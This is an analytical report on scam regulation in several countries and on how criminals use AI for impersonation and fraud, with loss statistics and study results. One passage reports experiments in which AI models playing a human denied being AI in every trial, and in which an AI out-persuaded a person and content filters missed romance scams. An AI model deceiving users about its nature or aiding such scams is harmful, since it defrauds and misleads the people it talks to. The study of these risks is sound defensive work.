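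Singapore's rules for platforms cover more scams. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act, in force since February 2024, the government can order platforms to remove scam content and can set preventive measures for designated services, which now include WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook and TikTok. Scam cases then fell by 27.6 per cent, from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). On designated services they fell by about 37 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Singapore tightens online scam safeguards for major platforms* (2026).

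The larger fall on designated services suggests that the rules helped, although police and banks introduced other measures at the same time. In the first half of 2026, cases fell by another 14.4 per cent and losses by 17.9 per cent compared with the same period of 2025, Goh (2026) told parliament in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*.

Some criminals adapted. Scam cases on TikTok rose by 37.8 per cent in 2025 while those on all the other main platforms fell, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). TikTok doesn't seem to have been on the original 2024 list of designated services, so scammers may have moved there from the services that were. Cases in which criminals posed as government officials more than doubled. In response, the police ordered Apple, Google and Meta to take specific measures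 against impersonation.

Singapore tightened its rules again with codes issued in August 2026. Messaging services must get users' consent before unknown contacts can add them to groups. Social networks must verify advertisers' identities and accept financial adverts aimed at Singapore only from licensed providers.

A law passed in September 2026 raises the maximum penalty for breaking such codes from S$1 million to S$10 million and lets officials impose it without going to court. The old maximum was less than the S$4.9 million that one victim lost to criminals who posed as officials on WhatsApp and other platforms.

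The law also lets authorities act faster. Police can order a company to disable an account for up to 30 days, renewable once, if they suspect that somebody will use it for a scam. Software can issue orders to remove scam content, and the head of a government agency is responsible for those orders. Acting faster risks mistakes, and CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members of parliament worried that innocent people would lose access to their bank accounts. Account holders can appeal to the head of the police rather than a court.

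### Australia: one law for banks, phone companies and platforms

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, phone companies and platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. The Act took effect in February 2025, but in *Scams Prevention Framework*, ASIC, the regulator responsible for banks, says most duties start on 31 March 2027. The government first had to designate the industries covered, which it did on 22 May 2026. It announced the designation six days later, which may be why sources disagree about the designation date.

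Companies that break the rules face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Victims can sue for damages and can also complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free dispute service that will start hearing these cases in March 2027.

The framework makes compensation depend on fault. In the fake investment example, the customer would have to show that the bank, the platform or both failed to take "reasonable steps". The platform might blame the bank for letting the payment through, while the bank might blame the platform for showing the advert. The government has proposed rules for dividing the cost between them. It has also proposed automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, partly to avoid spending heavily on investigating small claims.

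Critics think victims will find this process difficult. NICE Actimize's *The 2026 Status of the Australian Scam Prevention Framework* (2026), a paper from a fraud-software company that draws on a submission by consumer groups, warns that firms will certify their own compliance and that "reasonable steps" is vague. The draft codes partly address the vagueness, because following them would be the main test of whether a firm took reasonable steps, according to Bright Law's *Scams Prevention Framework draft Codes*.

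British customers can get refunds more easily because they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Australia could match that and still make platforms pay by having the bank refund the customer first and then recover money from other firms. However, the proposed automatic refunds cover only small losses.

The framework has no results yet. Reported losses had already fallen from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.03 billion in 2024, before its duties applied. *AFCA’s expanded scam powers raise new questions for insurance brokers* (Sanjose, 2026) gives a more recent figure of A$2.18 billion, so the decline seems to have stopped. Under existing rules, phone companies blocked 109.9 million scam calls and 41.1 million scam texts in the last three months of 2025 (Australian Treasury, *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams*, 2026). These totals have the same weakness as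 banks' figures for prevented fraud, because one criminal can make thousands of calls.

Before the framework was implemented, ASIC had already secured an A$35 million penalty against a retail bank for failings in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* (2026).

### European and British duties on platforms

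Under the EU's provisional deal on payment rules, reached in November 2025, a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to repay banks that had refunded the victims. This would give banks a reason to report scam adverts and platforms a reason to act on the reports. But the platform would owe nothing for victims who paid before anybody reported the advert, and a criminal could replace a removed advert with a new one.

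A second gap is that the platform repays the bank, not the customer, so it pays nothing if the bank hasn't given a refund. This matters most for fake investments, because they often start with an advert and banks would have no general duty to refund them.

Another part of the deal could be more useful against those scams. It would require companies that advertise financial services on the largest platforms and search engines to show that they are legally allowed to offer them. This could stop a scam advert before anyone sees it, although criminals may get around the check by stealing a licensed firm's identity.

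Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in October 2023, requires platforms to reduce the risk of fraudulent posts and remove them quickly. These duties took effect in March 2025, and Ofcom can fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue. The Act also gives the largest services duties on paid scam adverts, but a minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026), indicates that these were not fully in force in April 2026.

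The government left online financial fraud out of the first draft of the Online Safety Bill in May 2021 and added it after complaints from the financial industry, according to Richmond's *Second reading of Online Safety Bill in parliament*. It added duties covering paid adverts in March 2022, and at least four years passed without them taking full effect.

Neither the Act nor the government's 2026 fraud strategy makes platforms contribute to refunds. The strategy urges companies to share information, and the industry is helping the government set up an Online Crime Centre for that purpose. UK Finance welcomed the strategy but wants enforceable duties, including identity checks on marketplace sellers and secure payments within the marketplace. Keeping payments within the marketplace could prevent many purchase scams, because criminals often persuade buyers to pay by bank transfer instead.

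Some members of the House of Lords want to go further. In a January 2026 debate in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a speaker cited the Payment Systems Regulator's finding that over half of APP scams originate on Meta's platforms, and argued that technology companies would not take fraud seriously until they were liable for it. The behaviour of British receiving banks after October 2024 supports this argument. However, a receiving bank can see the stolen money arrive, while a platform may see only an ordinary advert and never learn whether anybody paid.

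### US rules on impersonation and AI voices

US regulators have also targeted impersonation directly. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary election. The calls showed a number associated with a local Democratic Party figure. On 8 February, 18 days after the calls began, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so automated calls that use them generally need the recipient's prior consent.

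The ruling came quickly because the FCC was interpreting an existing law and had already begun an inquiry into AI calls in November 2023. It took effect immediately. But someone already committing fraud won't ask for consent, so the ruling mainly helps regulators to punish callers they can identify and to pressure the companies that carry their calls.

The New Hampshire case shows how much regulators still rely on older rules. In September 2024, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for illegal spoofing under the 2009 Act, not for using an AI voice. Lingo Telecom, which had signed the calls at level A despite the false number, agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025.

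That same month, the US Supreme Court ruled that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law. A judge could therefore decide that some AI-generated voices are not "artificial" under that law, although this seems unlikely for a cloned voice in an automated call.

The FTC's rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took effect on 1 April 2024, a little over two years after the FTC began work on it. Such impersonation was already illegal, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed the FTC's main way of recovering victims' money through the federal courts. The rule lets the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties directly in federal court.

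In the rule's first year, the FTC brought five cases under it and shut down 13 websites that impersonated the agency. Some of the cases were against companies that sold student debt relief while claiming links to the US Department of Education. These companies operated in the United States and had assets a court could freeze, so they were much easier to pursue than an anonymous caller overseas.

The 2024 rule doesn't cover somebody who poses as a private individual, such as a caller who imitates a grandchild and asks for bail money. The FTC proposed covering such cases when it adopted the rule, citing the growing threat from AI-generated imitations. It also sought comments on making companies liable if they provide tools or services that they know, or have reason to know, a customer will use for illegal impersonation. Makers of voice-cloning software could then be liable, as well as the people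 who misuse it.

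## How AI is used in impersonation and scams, and how fast losses are growing

Criminals use AI to write and translate messages, copy voices and faces, and forge identity documents, but how much they steal this way is far less certain. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses in complaints that mentioned AI at $893m. That figure leaves out losses from victims who never noticed the AI and probably includes some scams that didn't use any. It also has no equivalent from earlier years.

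Attackers also used AI in more computer break-ins in autumn 2026. Unlike scammers, these attackers get past software instead of persuading somebody to pay, and their break-ins account for very little of the $893m.

### What AI changes at each stage of a scam

A scammer has to find a victim, gain the victim's trust, obtain a payment and move the money out of reach. AI helps much more with the first two stages than with the last two.

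| Stage | What AI makes cheaper or more convincing | What it changes little |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a victim | First messages in many versions and languages | Access to phone numbers, accounts and adverts |
| Gaining trust | Fluent replies, more conversations per worker, a familiar voice or face | The need for a believable story |
| Obtaining the payment | An executive's voice or face on a call | The bank's checks and the victim's last doubts |
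| Moving the money | Forged images for opening accounts | The need for mule accounts and people to run them |

AI's effect on the cost of running scams could matter most. A conversation is worth having if the chance of success is greater than its cost divided by the amount a successful one brings in. Suppose a typical theft is $5,000. A scammer who spends $50 per conversation needs one success in 100 to break even. If the cost falls to $1, one in 5,000 is enough, so it becomes profitable to target people who were once too unlikely to fall for the scam.

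Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, described how absurd stories helped email scammers in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending emails cost almost nothing, but answering replies took work, and an absurd story put off everyone except the most trusting. If software answers the replies, scammers have less reason to put sceptical people off.

The best evidence of how scammers use AI comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom traffickers had forced into the job. The other 30 included managers,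 money launderers and AI specialists.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history. At least three quarters of the 34 also described brief video calls with a swapped face. Fewer than 35 per cent described early attempts at automation, such as one worker using AI to chat with several victims at once. The researchers found these people through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so the answers show that AI is common in such compounds but not how common it is among scammers generally.

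Nobody reported a fully automated scam. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI models by the message, so the cost of pursuing a target (c) had not fully fallen to the level that would make unlikely targets worthwhile. Senior staff also took over to ask for large sums, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work.

SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) gives a similar account, from an August 2026 talk by Eric Huber, who investigates criminal groups for TD Bank. Huber showed software that looked like a sales team's dashboard, with daily targets and suggested replies. He said such tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate it.

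Even so, AI could replace a lot of labour. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent worked on first contact and building trust, according to Gressel and colleagues. If AI did all of that work, about 40 people could run the same number of scams. To run many more scams, the operation would need more senior staff and more ways to launder the proceeds.

AI gives criminals some help with laundering. SmarterArticles reports that Nigerian fraud rings used a kit that forges pictures of a person holding an identity document, complete with a false location, to pass banks' identity checks. Fake identities could make mule accounts easier to open, but they don't hide the suspicious payments that follow.

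### A week of texting with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust as well as a person. For seven days, 22 participants each texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each and believing both were human. One partner was a university recruit with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that imitated the way people text. Both followed a plan for the week that the researchers had drawn from scam playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

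| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall trust | Higher for the AI (p = 0.007) |
| Emotional trust | Higher for the AI (p = 0.004) |
| Feeling of connection | Higher for the AI (p = 0.020) |
| Reliability | No clear difference (p = 0.076) |
| Trust in online communication | No clear difference (p = 0.085) |
| Installed the app | 46% for the AI, 18% for the human |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if people trusted both partners equally. The result for overall trust is therefore fairly strong for such a small study.

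The result for the app is weaker than the percentages make it look. Of the 22 people, ten installed the app the AI recommended and four installed the one the human recommended. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on how many people installed both. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and 0.18 if none of them did. The partners also gave different excuses for their requests, and the human suggested a puzzle app while the AI suggested a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful.

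Trained amateurs are also a weak comparison for the AI, because they had neither the months of practice nor the fear of punishment that drives workers in a scam compound. They chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, and participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI. The AI may have won partly because it was more attentive, but a criminal using it would have the same advantage.

The study's other limits could have biased the results in either direction. Participants came mainly from a university community and were probably better than most victims at using technology, which should have made them harder to fool. But they had agreed to keep talking, whereas most strangers ignore a scammer's first message. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out. Nobody risked any money, and the study lasted only a week, much less time than many real scams.

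When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers put this down to hindsight, since victims often recognise warning signs only after a scam ends. The result also suggests that the clues were there and that a well-timed warning might help people notice them, though the study didn't test whether warnings help.

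AI companies' safeguards did little to help. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human character, then asked them whether they were AIs. The models denied it in all 300 trials. The team also ran three content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only 2 per cent of them, and for the wrong reasons, although it flagged 98 per cent of tax scams in a separate set. Friendly messages contain nothing harmful to detect until somebody asks for money. The filters tested mostly look for abusive language rather than fraud, and newer models and filters may do better.

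### Phishing emails and cloned voices

AI seems to have caught up with skilled people at writing phishing emails, which try to make the reader click a harmful link. In a 2023 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 30 to 44 per cent of recipients clicked links in emails written by GPT-4, against 69 to 79 per cent for emails people wrote using expert rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested AI that first researched each target online. This time, 54 per cent of recipients clicked links in the AI's emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for generic spam.

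That study had only 101 participants in four groups, so each percentage could easily be off by 20 points. The results support the claim that AI can compete with experts, but the sample is too small to show which is better. The saving in labour may matter more, because a criminal who can't afford an expert to research each target could afford software that does it.

Less personal emails drew a much lower click rate. In 2025 Heiding and Reuters sent phishing emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked. The rate may have been lower because the emails weren't based on research about each person, but the two groups of volunteers were also very different. Neither experiment tested what happened after the click, and most people who click a link never lose any money.

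Experiments show that voice clones are hard to recognise by ear. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played listeners pairs of recordings. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether a single voice was natural, they correctly identified AI voices about 60 per cent of the time.

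Nadine Lavan and colleagues found something similar in *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic* (2025). Their listeners judged 58 per cent of clones and 62 per cent of real recordings to be human. With equal numbers of each, that is an accuracy of (42 + 62)/2 = 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

These listeners heard short clips of strangers and knew that some were fake. A parent who gets a call from a crying child knows the voice much better, but is frightened, isn't thinking about AI and may have a poor phone line. The parent can also ask a question that only the child could answer, which the listeners couldn't do. Experiments with familiar voices in live calls would give a better estimate of the real risk.

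### Early cases and the tools available at the time

The first well-known reports of AI impersonation are also the least certain:

| Date of call | Target | Loss | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | British energy company | €220,000 | The company's insurer believed it; nobody published a recording or analysis |
| January 2020 | Hong Kong branch manager of a Japanese company | $35m | Investigators in the United Arab Emirates said so in a legal request; no public technical evidence |
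| January 2023 | Mother in Arizona, in a fake kidnapping | None | The mother recognised her daughter's voice; no public confirmation |
| April 2023 | Businessman in Fuzhou, China | 4.3m yuan, mostly recovered | Police said the caller had swapped faces on a video call |
| January 2024 | Arup, a British engineering company | HK$200m (about $25m) | Police and Arup both said so |

In the Arup case, an employee in Hong Kong received a message that seemed to come from the company's finance chief in London and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam but was reassured by a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Police said the criminals had probably prepared the video in advance from public footage. The people on screen gave orders and hardly interacted with the employee, so the criminals may not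 have needed software that could imitate someone live.

The tools were available well before that. *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) traces the word "deepfake" to 2017, and free face-swapping software followed in early 2018. In June 2018, Google researchers described a way to copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, and a student released a free version in mid-2019. ElevenLabs opened an online service that was much easier to use in January 2023.

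The energy company's loss therefore came a few months before free software for copying voices from short samples became available. The caller could still have used AI, because the start-up Lyrebird had demonstrated voice copying in 2017, but a talented human mimic is a serious possibility. The Arizona call came in the same month as the ElevenLabs launch, and a caller may not need a cloned voice to imitate a sobbing child for a few seconds.

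Any decision lag for AI impersonation starts in 2019 if the insurer was right, or in 2023 if the first case must have police confirmation. Arup's loss came about four and a half years after the free voice software was released, but only about a year after ElevenLabs launched. Earlier frauds may have gone unnoticed, so the real delay between a tool's release and its first use in fraud was probably shorter.

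### Company fraud in 2026

The largest recent cases use AI for only part of the deception. In November 2026, US prosecutors unsealed charges against three people over an alleged $129m fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence", but ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes voice and video imitation.

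According to the indictment, the group targeted thousands of companies over more than 18 months. A typical attempt began with an email to the accounts department, apparently from the chief executive, about a confidential deal. On a phone or video call, the group used AI to copy the executive's voice and sometimes their face. The fake executive told the employee to contact a lawyer, who was a member of the group following a handwritten script. The fake lawyer asked for large transfers to accounts around the world, and the group converted the money into cryptocurrency. No court has ruled on these allegations.

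The scam needed a script as well as AI. According to Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, if an employee asked whether anyone else had signed the confidentiality agreement, the lawyer in the script would say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. This made it awkward for the employee to check with a colleague.

In one attempt, which began with an email on 8 October 2024, the group allegedly tried to take about $2.85m from a New York investment bank. A fake voice fooled an employee into authorising a transfer, but the employee couldn't release the money alone, and the bank's back office stopped the transfer. Police arrested the three suspects between June and September 2026, at least 20 months after the email.

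An Italian case shows what can happen when criminals deceive someone with more authority. In February 2026 Fideuram, a private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo, sent about €95m abroad, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Fideuram's chairman had received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, and then heard an AI copy of a well-known lawyer's voice. The criminals also used emails, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram sembra uscita da un* (2026). The chairman believed the request and told the finance department to arrange the transfers, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026).

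About €36m was still missing in September, which implies that the bank had recovered roughly €59m. The press reported the case seven months after the transfers. Other companies may not have disclosed similar losses, so the number of published cases is a poor guide to the total.

Criminals can also steal such sums by simpler means. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO Into Transferring* reported that the head of a Singapore-based company had sent $36.3m to criminals who posed as its chairman on WhatsApp and invented an acquisition. The article presents this as a messaging scam, not an AI scam. In all three cases the criminals told a similar story, involving a senior person, a secret deal and an urgent payment. A cloned voice can make that story more convincing, but it is hard to say how many of the victims would have paid without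 one.

Asking a simple question can still expose a good imitation. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. When the executive asked which book Vigna had recently recommended, the caller hung up.

### What the FBI counted in 2025

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2 per cent of all complaints. Losses in these complaints came to $893m, about 4 per cent of the $20.877bn total. The average loss was roughly $40,000, twice the average for all complaints, mainly because so many of the AI complaints concerned investments.

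The share of complaints that mentioned AI varied widely between crimes:

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints of this type | Losses ($m) | Share of losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | 632.0 | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | 12.6 | 3.5% |
| Romance and family emergencies | 626 | 2.7% | 19.0 | 2.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | 1.2% | 19.5 | 0.9% |
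| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | 7.1 | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | 30.3 | 1.0% |

Business email compromise means posing as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payments, as in the Arup case. The shares in the table could be too low because the FBI's breakdown of AI complaints by crime type may be incomplete. The FBI gives each complaint only one type, so the breakdown should add up to the headline totals, but it comes to 13,496 complaints and $799m, well short of them.

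Investment scams made up at least 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. Victims reported losing only a little over $5m to calls that imitate a relative in trouble, although these calls get a lot of publicity. Crimes the FBI classes as cyber threats, such as data breaches and ransomware, accounted for 144 of the AI-related complaints and about $6m of the losses.

AARP, an organisation for older Americans, points out that older people lost $352m of the $893m lost to AI scams. That is 39 per cent, close to the 37 per cent of all reported losses that fell on people aged 60 and over. On these figures, AI scams don't seem to hit older people much harder than other online crime does.

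The biggest problem is the FBI's definition, which counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI. Victims can easily miss AI that polished a message, translated it or cloned a voice. They can also suspect AI wrongly, as when someone who has read about voice cloning blames it for a call from a human mimic. Listeners in Lavan's study mistook 38 per cent of real human voices for artificial ones. An investment scam that promises profits from "AI trading software" would also fit the definition, even if a person wrote every message and the software didn't exist.

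A simple formula shows how little the 2 per cent figure reveals. Let a be the share of complaints in which criminals used AI, r the chance that such a complaint mentions it, and f the chance that any other complaint mentions AI. Then:

share mentioning AI = ar + (1 − a)f

If criminals used AI in 20 per cent of cases, and 10 per cent of those victims and 0.25 per cent of the others mentioned it, then 2.2 per cent of complaints would mention AI. The share would also be 2.2 per cent if criminals used AI in only 1 per cent of cases, and 50 per cent of those victims and 1.7 per cent of the others mentioned it. Both sets of numbers are invented, but complaints alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

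SecureWorld's article on the report, *FBI*, calls the $893m "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right, since every insider Gressel and colleagues asked in 2024 and 2025 used AI, while only 6 per cent of investment complaints mentioned it. But the figure isn't a strict minimum, because some of the complaints may involve no AI. The FBI argues that the gap between $632m and the more than $8bn lost to all investment scams shows that many victims don't realise AI is involved. The gap alone can't show this, because it would be the same if most of those scams hadn't used AI.

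The New York indictment is another reason to think the count is low. One group's alleged $129m over a little more than 18 months is around $80m a year, while the FBI recorded only $30m of AI-related business email compromise in 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the group's victims were outside the United States and would not normally complain to the FBI. Still, American victims may have reported the fraud without mentioning AI, or not reported it at all.

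### Are losses growing faster because of AI?

The $893m can't show how fast losses are growing, because the FBI didn't record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024. The 2025 report was the first with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Even a second year of data could mislead, because if twice as many victims learned to recognise AI, the number of AI complaints could nearly double without any change in the crime.

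Total losses go back further and cover every kind of internet crime:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses ($bn) | 4.2 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 16.6 | 20.9 |
| Change on the year before | | +64% | +49% | +21% | +33% | +26% |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Losses grew faster in percentage terms in the two years before that than in any year since, although the two largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025. Total losses did not jump suddenly when AI tools became widely available, but growth might have slowed even more without them.

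A sharper rise appears in 2025 among people aged 60 and over, for whom the FBI publishes three years of losses by type of crime:

| Losses reported by people aged 60 and over ($m) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 1,243 | 1,834 | 3,519 |
| Technical support | 590 | 982 | 1,041 |
| Romance and family emergencies | 357 | 389 | 584 |
| Business email compromise | 382 | 385 | 568 |
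| Government impersonation | 180 | 208 | 413 |

Older people's losses from government impersonation doubled in a year, and their losses from romance scams and business email compromise rose by about half. All three depend on pretending to be somebody else, so AI could well have contributed. But complaints from older people rose by 37 per cent in 2025, which may partly reflect a greater willingness to report. The FBI may also have changed how it records complaints. Phishing complaints from older people rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024, an eightfold increase that is hard to explain by crime alone.

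Criminals in Britain had the same AI tools, but losses there from bank and police impersonation fell between 2023 and 2025. Better impersonation tools don't always lead to larger losses, and the increase in American losses probably also has other causes.

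## Which mechanisms shortened the lag, and whether they fit the pace of AI

The fall in British impersonation losses suggests that defences can sometimes keep up with AI, but most defences against earlier payment fraud took years to arrive. In the table, lags are in years unless marked otherwise, "≥" means at least, "≤" means at most, and a question mark marks an uncertain start or end date.

| Defence | Decision lag | Rollout lag | Effect lag | Who bore the loss before | Who could prevent it | What firms had to replace |
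|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cap on credit card losses, 1970 | 11? | 3 months | Unknown | Cardholders | Issuers, merchants | Contract terms |
| US cap on debit card losses, 1978 | ≤9? | 3 months | Unknown | Account holders | Banks | Contract terms |
| British limit on cash card losses, 1992 | 10? (25+ to a law) | Unknown | Unknown | Account holders | Banks | Contract terms |
| British chip cards | ≥9? | 2–4? | 3? | Mainly issuers | Issuers and merchants together | Cards, terminals |
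| US chip cards | ≥18? | 6–7? | Not reached by 2021 on signature-type debit | Mainly issuers | Issuers and merchants together | Cards, terminals, fuel pumps |
| European strong authentication | 18? | 5–6 | Unknown | Mainly online merchants | Issuers and merchants together | Checkout software, login methods |
| Falcon fraud scoring | No rule | 1–2 months per bank, ≤9 across the US | Unknown | Mainly issuers | Issuers | Software |
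| PayPal's fraud controls | No rule | Months | Unknown | PayPal | PayPal | Its own software |
| British scam refunds | ≥7 | Under 10 months | Unknown | Victims, some sending banks | Both banks, platforms | Claims procedures |
| US call signing | 15? | ≥5, perhaps unfinished | Unknown | People who took the calls | Phone companies | Older network equipment |

British chip cards are the only case with a usable effect lag, so these cases are poor evidence of what makes fraud fall sooner. They can help explain why some institutions acted sooner than others.

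Wherever both figures exist, the decision lag is longer than the rollout lag and is typically about ten years. A mechanism that only speeds up rollout therefore shortens the smaller part of the delay. Rollout took months when banks had to change contracts or procedures, and years when someone had to buy equipment.

Five mechanisms might explain the faster cases: making whoever controls the defence bear the loss, setting a fixed deadline, using a defence that one operator can update, making participation compulsory, and publishing data. Ten cases can't prove that any of them worked, because five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways and several cases had three or four at once. The sample also isn't random. Nearly every case ended in some kind of defence, and the PayPal competitors that closed because of fraud are missing. Regulators also tend to compel firms after voluntary measures have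 stalled, which can make compulsion look slow when the delay came from a harder problem.

### Loss and control in the same hands

PayPal paid for the fraud on its system and owned the software that could stop it, so it could act without a new rule or a partner's help. Its loss rate halved in one quarter. British receiving banks had useful controls against mule accounts for years, and many made more use of them once they had to pay half of each refund.

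US card issuers adopted chips about ten years after Britain, even though they had borne most counterfeit losses for decades. This was partly because a chip protects nobody until the shop buys a terminal. Bearing the loss seems to speed up adoption most when the same firm controls the whole defence. A firm that controls only part of it may find it cheaper to shift the loss to someone else.

Splitting a loss also weakens the incentive. A firm that bears a share λ of the losses will pay for a defence that costs k and prevents D only if:

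λD > k

Suppose a new control at the receiving bank costs £60 and would prevent £100 of scam losses. Under Britain's equal split, that bank saves only £50, so it won't buy the control unless the sending bank contributes. The equal split is still much better than the old position, when the receiving bank's share of the losses, λ, was usually zero.

Much of the power to stop AI scams lies outside the banks. *Scams Move From the Inbox to the Text Screen* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that a bank can score a transaction but can't see the text message that persuaded the customer to make it. Messaging services and social networks are better placed to see it, but in Britain they pay none of the victim's refund. Charging them a share would shift some of the loss to companies that have some control over the scams. But unless the total charged exceeded the loss, it would also reduce the banks' share and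 weaken their incentive to look for mule accounts.

### Deadlines that held and deadlines that slipped

A deadline can stop two groups from waiting for each other to act. US card issuers and shops each had reason to delay adopting chips until the other did, and the liability shift of October 2015 gave both a date to work towards.

Deadlines often slipped. The deadline for US fuel pumps moved by three and a half years, and the British deadline for strong authentication by two and a half. Fuel retailers were waiting for equipment and installers, online shops and banks had to change their systems together, and the pandemic delayed both groups. Banks could mostly comply with the legal caps on card losses and the British refund rule on their own. This suggests that a deadline is credible when firms can meet it without waiting for others, which is also when they least need coordination.

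Another drawback of a public deadline is that criminals can see it too. Fraud losses at US petrol stations rose while pumps still accepted magnetic stripes, possibly because thieves were exploiting those pumps while they could.

For AI scams, what the deadline requires may matter more than the date. Europe adopted its authentication law in 2015, and by the time Britain fully enforced it in 2022, criminals were already persuading customers to give up their passcodes. A rule that requires a specific technique can be out of date before it takes effect. Firms can change techniques if the rule instead requires a result, such as a refund or a maximum fraud rate. Online merchants in Australia, for example, can use any check that keeps their fraud rate within a limit of 20 basis points.

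### Defences that one operator can update

Banks took 30 to 60 days to install Falcon, and Stripe now trains and tests new fraud models every day. No other defence in the table is nearly as fast. An operator that controls its own software can respond to a new scam without needing agreement from legislatures, standards bodies or shopkeepers, which removes the decision lag and most of the rollout lag.

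This speed has limits. Daily retraining does little to stop an investment scam that victims won't report for a year. The operator can also make mistakes just as quickly, as PayPal did when its staff froze legitimate accounts. A fast update at one bank doesn't protect customers of another, which is why Falcon still took up to nine years to cover most US credit card payments.

If most banks buy the same system, a criminal who learns to get past it at one bank can probably get past it at the others. The historical cases include no clear example of this, but the risk still seems real because AI would let criminals cheaply test many versions of a scam and keep the ones that worked.

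### Compulsory participation

Some defences work only when nearly everybody joins. If a bank with 10 per cent of transfers joins a data exchange that already includes half the market, the share of payments covered at both ends rises from about 25 to 36 per cent. The new member pays its own joining costs, but customers of the banks already in the exchange get much of the benefit. If the decision is left to the banks, too few will join, or they will join too late.

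British experience fits this argument. In 2020, name checks reached banks that handled about 90 per cent of transfers, after the regulator ordered the largest banking groups to introduce them. The voluntary data exchange was still only a plan in July 2026, three years after its pilot began.

US call signing is the main counterexample. Congress made it compulsory in 2019, but in August 2026 it was still unclear whether most calls carried a signature. Old equipment stayed in use, and regulators gave many smaller companies extra time. The requirement also didn't ensure quality, because a careless phone company can comply by vouching for customers it hardly knows. On the day Singapore's government confirmed new duties for phone companies, the companies said they already met them.

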